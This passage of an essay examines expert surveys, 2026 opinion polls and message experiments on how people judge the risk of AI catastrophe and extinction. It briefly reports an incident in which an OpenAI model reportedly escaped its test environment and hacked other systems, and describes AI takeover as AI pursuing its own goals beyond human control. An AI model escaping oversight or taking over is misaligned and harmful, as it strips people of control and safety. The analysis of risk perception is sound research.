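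The surveys mostly don't show that financial interest explains the disagreement. People whose salaries and shares depend on AI have a motive to believe that it is safe, so if this motive shaped their views, researchers in industry should worry less than those in universities. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% in both groups, and Karanam found that about 3% of each group named existential risk. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but they were less inclined to say that safety work wastes time. Only about 16% of the respondents worked in industry, so neither difference is strong evidence.

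This is a weak test of incentives. University researchers also benefit from enthusiasm about AI, through grants, consulting and the prospect of a job at a company. Safety researchers may have the opposite incentive, because their funding can depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Open Philanthropy, one such donor, funded both the 2023 survey and the eight-week study. A better test, which none of these surveys ran, would compare people who own shares in AI companies with similar people who don't, or follow researchers as they change jobs.

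Incentives could also affect what people do without changing what they believe. An engineer may put the risk at 10% in an anonymous survey, then not mention it at a meeting about whether to release a model. Surveys of belief would not measure this effect.

Psychological discounting has the least direct evidence. None of these studies measured whether AI catastrophe felt remote, abstract or too large to imagine. The closest evidence is Field's finding that 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence "is too far away to be worth worrying about". He defined it as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Some of those who agreed may have expected it to take many decades. Yet the researchers in the 2023 survey, who came from similar conferences, collectively gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2027. If Field's respondents had similar expectations,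 some of them were setting aside a danger they thought might be only a few years off.

Of Field's respondents, 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may think the risks are exaggerated but still deserve some work, which is a coherent position. They may also be endorsing a responsibility they don't expect to act on. Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing what researchers believe with how they spend their time.

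### High estimates and work at AI companies

Some prominent researchers now expect a catastrophe much sooner than the typical survey answer implies. In public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI with human feedback, said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he was not giving a probability of extinction, so his figures aren't directly comparable with the surveys.

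Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence and both figures assume the same conditions, they imply about a 30% chance that superintelligence built this soon would take over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

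Like other short records without a disaster, a year without a takeover would be weak evidence about whether Christiano was right. Someone who first thought a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk equally likely would lower her confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to 47%. His prediction about superintelligence is easier to test because he gives it a much higher probability.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. He and Christiano are respected specialists whose views deserve attention. But we can't infer what most experts believe from two people known partly for their warnings, any more than we could from two well-known skeptics.

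Both men also have roles at companies that build the most advanced AI. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI companies should stop work on better algorithms now and resume only when they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

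People disagree about whether those with such beliefs should work at these companies. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged employees who prioritize safety to leave. A safety researcher can make a company's products more useful and its assurances more credible, which may help it attract customers and staff and build dangerous systems sooner. If many such employees left together, their departure would also give the public and governments a warning that would be hard to miss.

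The case for staying is that the company would probably carry on without anyone who left, and might replace a worried researcher with someone less careful. Outsiders usually can't examine unreleased models or object to a decision before the company makes it, and a board member has more influence than most outside critics.

Which side is right depends on what would happen if a particular person left:

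net effect on risk = risk added by helping the company − risk removed by doing safer work than a replacement would

Nobody has measured either quantity, and both surely differ from job to job. Making models more capable is harder to justify than testing them for dangerous behavior. So a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and stays at an AI company isn't necessarily ignoring her own estimate, since she may believe that leaving would make things worse. But her salary and shares give her an incentive to believe that, and she would do well to ask someone with no stake in the answer.

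## Polls on what the public believes, fears and prioritizes about AI

In American polls from 2026, alarm about AI ranges from 6% to 73%, depending on the question. Most of the contradiction disappears if we sort the questions by the response they measure. Two more polls supplement the ones from The Argument and Quinnipiac University. One is a Politico poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The other is by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC), reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

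| Response | Poll | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The Argument, May 29–June 3, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Belief | Politico, September 13–15, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Worry | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 24–27, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
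| Priority | The Argument, same poll | The voter's two top issues | 6% named AI |
| Priority | AP-NORC, October 8–12, 1,119 adults | The most important issues in the person's vote, with no limit | 35% included AI |

Politico's question about belief differs from the other one because a person can call a one-in-ten risk significant without thinking the event likely. In that poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. Neither published result gives a time frame, so someone who expects machines to replace humanity around the year 2700 can truthfully answer "likely" without expecting it to happen in her grandchildren's lifetimes. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study likewise saw almost no danger before 2100 but a substantial one over a thousand years.

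### What a "likely" answer is worth

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. Suppose a share *a* of the sample would say yes to any question of this kind, and a share *t* of the others really think extinction likely. The poll will then find

observed share = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *t*

If the observed share is 27% and *a* is 10%, *t* is only 19%. The 10% is illustrative, but even a modest tendency to agree can inflate the measured belief in an unlikely event.

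Respondents' tendency to agree with survey questions can't fully explain these results, because they distinguish between dangers. When YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in March 2026, 84% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

Pollsters can also avoid the problem by offering opposing answers. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development may want something in between.

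Answering a poll also commits people to nothing. If 17% of American adults sincerely thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, there would be about 45 million of them, and no movement against AI is anywhere near that size. People who believe a disaster is coming may not join a protest, especially if the disaster has no date. But far fewer voters contact officials about climate change than say they would, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI to be different.

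People's probabilities are also unstable. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American estimate for extinction this century was 5%. That is compatible with 27% of voters calling extinction from AI likely, since half of a sample can answer 5% or less while a quarter answers 60%. But asking one extra question halved people's threshold for giving extinction top priority. A voter who picks "likely" from a short list may not have a particular number in mind.

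A respondent may also be using the question to express her opinion of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies and another 29% had little. Distrust this strong could lead people to choose the most damning answer available.

But distrust could also lead people to call extinction unlikely, if they see the warnings as advertising. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products seem powerful. Pollsters could test for the effects of distrust by asking a random half of the sample about the companies before asking about extinction. If that half rated extinction less likely than the other half did, some people in the other half were probably using the extinction question to vent about the companies.

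The 27% is therefore best read as the share of voters willing to call extinction likely, which may be much larger than the share who expect it. Even if the share who expect it were half as large, it would still be far too large to say that the public dismisses the idea.

### Worry since 2023

YouGov has the longest record on worry. It asks how concerned people are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The wording is ambiguous, because some people may answer based on how likely they think the event is and others on how bad it would be. This ambiguity matters less for a trend than for a single figure, as long as people keep interpreting the question the same way.

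In 2023 YouGov put the question to 20,810 American adults and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. By late 2024 the total had dropped to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs. It was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, so the low figure doesn't simply reflect unfamiliarity, although people are poor judges of their own knowledge. YouGov (2025) found that concern increased again after March 2025.

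The recovery did not happen across the political spectrum. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If extinction is too abstract or too large for the human mind to worry about, that limit applies to everyone, so it can't explain why only one group became more worried. Politics is a more natural explanation, as it was for climate change.

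The political gap varies widely with the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

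Worry about survival can also be worry about how people will use AI, not only about runaway machines. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

In 2023, YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more people than AI did. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens picked up to three causes they thought most likely, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone can be very concerned about AI and still rank it below a danger they have known about since childhood.

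### The warnings of September 2026

Several of these polls followed a run of bad news about AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump dismissed talk of existential risk. The Express Tribune reported Politico's poll on the same day as a story about rogue OpenAI agents that had probed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

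Politico, CBS News, YouGov, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC all polled Americans about AI that month. The polls show that news organizations and pollsters were paying attention to AI, and the public probably was too, but they don't measure how much more often ordinary people thought about it.

The warnings seem to have increased worry, though we can't say by how much. YouGov described concern as rising quickly in its poll of September 18–21, but concern was already growing in 2025. In the March 2026 survey, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Since AI is a technology, the share concerned about AI doing this should have been no higher than 41%. By September it was 44% even among conservatives, which suggests a real rise within six months. But people don't always answer consistently, and naming AI may bring to mind a danger that "a technology" doesn't.

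Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. People may have become more afraid of the worst case without changing their minds about how AI will affect their everyday lives.

To isolate the effect of the September warnings, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question in August and October. We also don't know how long any effect lasted. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) asked about AI's effects on society as a whole, which a person can expect to be bad without fearing extinction.

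### Two issues or any number

In an early June poll, 6% of voters gave AI priority, and in a mid-October poll, 35% did. The two figures are hard to compare because voters could name only two issues in the first poll but as many as they liked in the second.

EconoTimes reports that in the October poll, 85% counted the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. (These figures probably describe registered voters. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives slightly lower ones for all adults, such as 83% for the economy.) They add up to 337%, so the average person chose at least 3.4 issues. Had there been a limit of two, and had every issue lost the same proportion of its support, the share for AI would have been

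35% × 2 / 3.37 ≈ 21%

However, a limit doesn't affect all issues equally. A man might list the economy, the cost of living, health care and AI. If he had to cut the list to two, he would keep AI only if he ranked it above at least two of the others. If about one in six of the people who included AI would have kept it, the share would be 6%, the same as The Argument found in June. The form of the question could therefore account for the whole difference.

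Other polls show that limiting how many issues people can choose lowers the figures even for the leading issues. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters to name the most important issue in their own words, and 28% said the economy. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 47% of registered voters chose the cost of living as the single most important factor in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Puts Cost of Living First in Midterm Votes as Trump Campaigns* (2026). Without a limit, both issues got about 85%. Figures are also high when people rate each issue separately. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

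The economy's support was about three times as high without a limit as when people named one issue. If AI's support also tripled, the 6% from June would become 18%, and the rest of the increase to 35% could reflect the September warnings. But an issue that few people put first should gain proportionally more than the economy without a limit, which leaves less for the warnings to explain. On the other hand, The Argument allowed two issues rather than one, so removing its limit should matter less. These comparisons are consistent with the warnings having a large effect or none. Most of the jump probably comes from the change in the question, because even if AI's support had doubled since June, it would have reached only 12% under the old limit.

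In Gallup's poll of registered voters from October 1 to 19, 30% called the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, according to EconoTimes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. Voters can hold both views because of their electricity bills, without thinking about human extinction, so neither result is much evidence of how they prioritize catastrophic risk.

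All these questions concern elections, and an issue can matter to people without helping them choose a candidate, especially if they trust neither party on it. In October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted more on 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the highest share for "neither" on any of the issues. In September AP-NORC asked a somewhat different question and found that 39% trusted neither party on AI.

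People appear to give AI risks much higher priority when asked about government policy. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to treat human control of AI as an extremely or very important priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. That question at least mentioned a drawback, though one that most respondents would not notice.

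### Britain

British polls from the same autumn also found growing unease. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings in September. In October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI companies. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons still used AI every week.

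The concerns in that last survey were mainly about privacy and trust. People can worry about those without ever having considered whether AI could kill them, so the results can't show whether Britons share Americans' beliefs about extinction. People who use AI weekly may still be sincerely worried about it, just as people who fear car accidents still drive to work.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Coleman and colleagues found higher estimates of extinction risk among Chinese respondents, but those estimates cover all causes, not just AI. The gap between what Americans believe about AI and what they prioritize may not exist in countries with different parties, different crises or a more favorable view of technology.

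### Which response is low

Americans take the risks of AI seriously, even if we discount the polls heavily. Nearly three quarters also express concern about human survival, including 38% who are very concerned. Most want the government to act, but AI ranks low among the issues that decide their votes.

Attention is harder to judge because none of these polls measured how often people think about AI unprompted. The best approach would be to adapt Yale's climate change questions. Until someone does this regularly, we can only guess that people's attention to AI is lower than their worry about it, as it is for climate change.

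Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think AI's dangers remain theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. They note that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain also recalls that until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls gave little indication of how badly its end would hurt Republicans.

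This is a reasonable account of job losses, though voters may want to protect factory work for reasons unrelated to AI. It applies less well to extinction, which nobody can experience in a mild form first. Worry about extinction also seems to have risen by September, even though most people had experienced nothing worse than alarming news.

Politicians have little electoral reason to act quickly on AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April and found that 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues in November, while 6% expected AI or data centers to be. A member of Congress who supports AI safety standards will please most of her constituents, but few are likely to vote her out if she does nothing.

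## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

Americans seem to have become more worried about AI and human survival by September 2026, but polls can't show whether that month's warnings were the cause. Experiments are better suited to this question because researchers decide who reads a warning.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. Half of the May participants were British, and everyone else was American.

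The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening paragraphs on one topic: AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the texts differed mainly in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about AI's threat to humanity changed the average rating.

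| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
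| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* values are adjusted because the team preregistered 69 hypotheses. Without the adjustment, about three of the 69 tests would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven results on present harms also rose, though only one increase was significant after adjustment. The seventh, from May, showed a drop large enough to take seriously, but the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The 95% interval for June, about −0.2 to 0.4, is consistent with a small distraction effect but not one as large as May's.

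The results don't fit the idea that people have a fixed pool of concern about AI, in which more concern about catastrophe would leave less for present harms. They agree with the pandemic panels, in which worry about the climate hardly fell. But participants rated what AI could do and how likely it was, which is closer to belief than to worry. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried about present risks", but the team actually found that people considered present harms more likely and more within AI's power, and expected catastrophes to have about the same impact.

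The experiments also can't show whether the two causes compete for news coverage or money. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but front-page space and foundation budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Events in the autumn of 2023, after a spring of extinction warnings, provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, while the British government's AI summit a few days later concentrated on catastrophic risks.

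### Longer warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. They compared the answers that 97 attentive readers gave before and after reading.

After reading, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The safety testing result is less secure than it looks, because the questions were different before and after the reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about the question closest to catastrophe, whether humans could lose control of AI.

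Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, in versions that either did or didn't use human terms, such as saying that AI systems "think". The wording made little or no difference. An article's claims about the dangers of AI probably matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard survey that tested the effect of a warning lasting about an hour. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a short talk. He then answered questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who also raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin wrote the report themselves.

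About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges, and the median jumped from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

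| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the self-described experts moved upward. There were only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers, so we can't conclude that expertise makes people resist the argument. But we would expect this pattern if people respond mainly to arguments they haven't heard before, and it resembles the result of the eight-week debate, in which well-informed people barely changed their minds.

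The survey had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have changed their answers without the talk. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker who had just finished, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the measured change is too large. A capable skeptic might also have shifted the same newcomers' views just as far in the other direction. To test this, organizers would have to randomly assign people to one speaker or the other.

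### Whether near and personal harms work better

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend talking about jobs and children instead. They openly aim to mobilize the public behind rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This gives them good reason to look for a message that works, but also a stake in the strategy they promote.

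A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages against one another. Someone who found all 18 alarming would still have had to call some of them the least compelling, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could distort the theme's score. A message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. In the team's focus groups, people who cared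 about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their observation that the public reacted strongly to news of suicides linked to chatbots, which are also reminders of death. People do underestimate exponential growth, but nobody has shown that this shapes opinion about AI. The third reason resembles the claim about psychological distance, which has replicated poorly. In the 63-country climate tournament, reading about local disasters slightly raised belief in climate change but didn't increase effort.

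Even if distance has no effect on people, they may still find messages about jobs more compelling because they think AI is more likely to take their jobs than to kill them.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates make people worry more about AI taking jobs, in a study described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they told 2,440 American adults that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. The nearer dates did not alarm people significantly more than the distant one, and support for measures such as retraining and a basic income hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing work compared with no date, perhaps because people found it more believable. Campaigners who give a nearer date may therefore make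 a danger seem more urgent but less believable.

A more elaborate method did make risks feel closer, though the risks did not come from AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. In one experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In another, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups read an expert's story on the same issue or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

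Compared with unrelated writing, the program made the risk feel much closer in both experiments, by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. But support for policy rose by 0.10 for science funding, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.67 for satellites. If closeness were enough to change policy views, support should have risen by similar amounts in both experiments. The satellite experiment used more sensitive questions about policy, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who knew little about an issue also tended to change more, so those in the satellite experiment may have learned that satellites matter as well as felt that the danger was close.

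Describing something that has already happened can make AI warnings more concrete. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the commercial research firm Engagious, describes focus groups from July and August in which people turned a dial to record their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified.

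The firm gives no figures, used no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so this is only a promising lead. Even a proper experiment with the same scripts wouldn't show that vividness persuades people, because the incident is evidence that an AI system can escape its developers' control, and a reasonable person who hadn't heard of it should become more concerned. To separate the effect of vividness from the effect of the evidence, researchers could describe the incident to one group as a story and to another in a dry technical summary. The closest existing test is Field's experiment on AI experts, which included a vivid account of the near future but was too small to detect a modest difference between passages.

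### From belief to priority

A message that changes people's minds may not change what they do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, or no statement.

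Of participants given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions, raised that by 6.7 percentage points. But it did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements made them about 3 points less willing. Trippenbach and colleagues consider jobs the best subject for mobilizing people.

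About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% of all participants did. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, which may have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement affected whether people signed.

The effect on policy views may not have lasted either. About two months later, the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference was about 5 points, so the team could have missed an effect half the original size.

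In the Harvard survey, 73% of respondents strongly agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 85% did afterwards. But people can agree with that statement without putting AI ahead of anything else. When Coleman and colleagues made people choose between prioritizing extinction risk and current problems, a lesson on weighing probabilities and consequences made no difference to their choices.

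People may not need to fear catastrophe to support rules meant to prevent it. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A warning might raise their estimate of the danger without increasing that support much, and they could still vote based on the cost of living. None of these experiments has shown that a message can make people rank AI above such issues months later.

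## Other explanations of low concern, and when it is a mistake

A voter may believe a warning about AI and still do nothing, without misperceiving anything. She may think that her own effort would achieve nothing, or that hardly anyone else is worried. Another voter may have considered the warning and found it unconvincing. Either voter could be making a mistake, but we have to look at their reasons to find out.

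### What one person can change

Suppose a voter puts the risk that AI will kill everyone at 10%, and ten hours of campaigning would lower that risk by one part in a billion, to 9.99999999%. (If a million people campaigned equally hard and together cut the risk by a thousandth, this would be the average contribution.) Her effort reduces the probability of extinction by

0.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that price, the benefit of her campaigning depends on whose deaths she counts.

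| Whose deaths she counts | Expected deaths prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.0000000001 | a tenth of a cent |
| Her own and ten relatives' | 0.0000000011 | 1.4 cents |
| All 340 million Americans' | 0.034 | $440,000 |
| All eight billion people's | 0.8 | $10 million |

If her ten hours are worth $200, the expected benefit of campaigning is far below that for her alone but far above it for humanity. Campaigning would be worth her time even if she valued a stranger's life at only one fifty-thousandth of her own. But if she acts purely in her own interest, she can believe in a 10% risk and stay home without discounting it. Staying home is harder to explain if she insists that all lives matter equally.

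Self-interested people can all lose this way. If the whole million campaigned, each person's chance of being killed would fall by one in ten thousand. That reduction would be worth $1,300 to her, for $200 of effort. But each would do slightly better by staying home while the others campaigned. The same goes for attention, because it takes many hours to learn enough about AI to judge the warnings, and a citizen who does so shares the benefits of her better vote with everyone else.

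The one-in-a-billion figure is only an illustration, and the true effect could be much smaller. Campaigners can also do harm by winning a bad policy. If a campaign has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal damage, its expected benefit is four fifths lower than if it were certain to help. A voter who cares about everyone should also be suspicious of the figure because it implies that she can save a life for $250, while the best-studied health charities need several thousand dollars to save one.

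A lack of influence doesn't fully explain low concern about AI. Naming AI as a top issue in a poll takes no effort, yet few voters did so when they could name only two issues. But people who expect to have no influence may never have thought about AI long enough to decide whether it is a priority.

### Misjudging what other people think

People are more willing to join an effort when they expect others to join, and they often underestimate how many would. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 on a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which occurs when many people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others don't.

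The misjudgment has appeared in other large surveys. In 2022 Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found that Americans thought 37–43% of the country supported major climate policies, when the true figures were 66–80%. People who have no idea may guess about half. That would explain why they underestimate a large majority, but not why their guesses fall below 50%. However, some of Andre's respondents may have been realistic rather than ignorant. Saying yes to a survey is free, so they may have been guessing how many people would really pay.

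Correcting the mistake may not achieve much. One of the 11 interventions in the 63-country climate experiment told participants how many people in their own country considered climate change an emergency. Like the other ten, it didn't lead them to plant more trees.

Americans may also underestimate one another's worry about AI. Pollsters could test this by asking people how worried they are and how worried they think others are. Anyone who considers concern about human survival a fringe view is mistaken, since 73% of Americans express it.

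People also look to others to decide whether there is an emergency at all. In their smoke experiment, Latané and Darley also tested groups of three strangers, none of them actors. If each person had been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone (75%), the chance that at least one would do so would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

In fact someone did so in only three of the eight groups.

Yudkowsky applied this experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks people in the room hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than visible smoke, but people respond to it readily because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks).

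The smoke experiment was small, but the bystander effect has held up with qualifications. Fischer and colleagues combined about 100 tests in 2011 and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, though the difference shrank in dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Philpot and colleagues examined security footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A larger crowd has more people who might act, even if each of them may do less.

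Everyone in the smoke-filled room could see the smoke, but most people can't inspect an AI system, so it is sensible for them to notice whether better-informed people are alarmed. Those people's reactions are only useful evidence if they have looked for themselves. If a million people are calm because everyone else is, their calm is little more evidence of safety than one person's.

Fear of embarrassment should matter less after September 2026. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how safety concerns took over public discussion of AI that month. The triggers were the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Worry about AI is now respectable enough that people who still do nothing probably have a reason other than embarrassment.

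### Failed predictions and long arguments

Sinha, who is skeptical of such alarm, says an episode like this has happened at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. Someone who has lived through several may reasonably pay less attention to the next, but how much less depends on what the warnings predicted.

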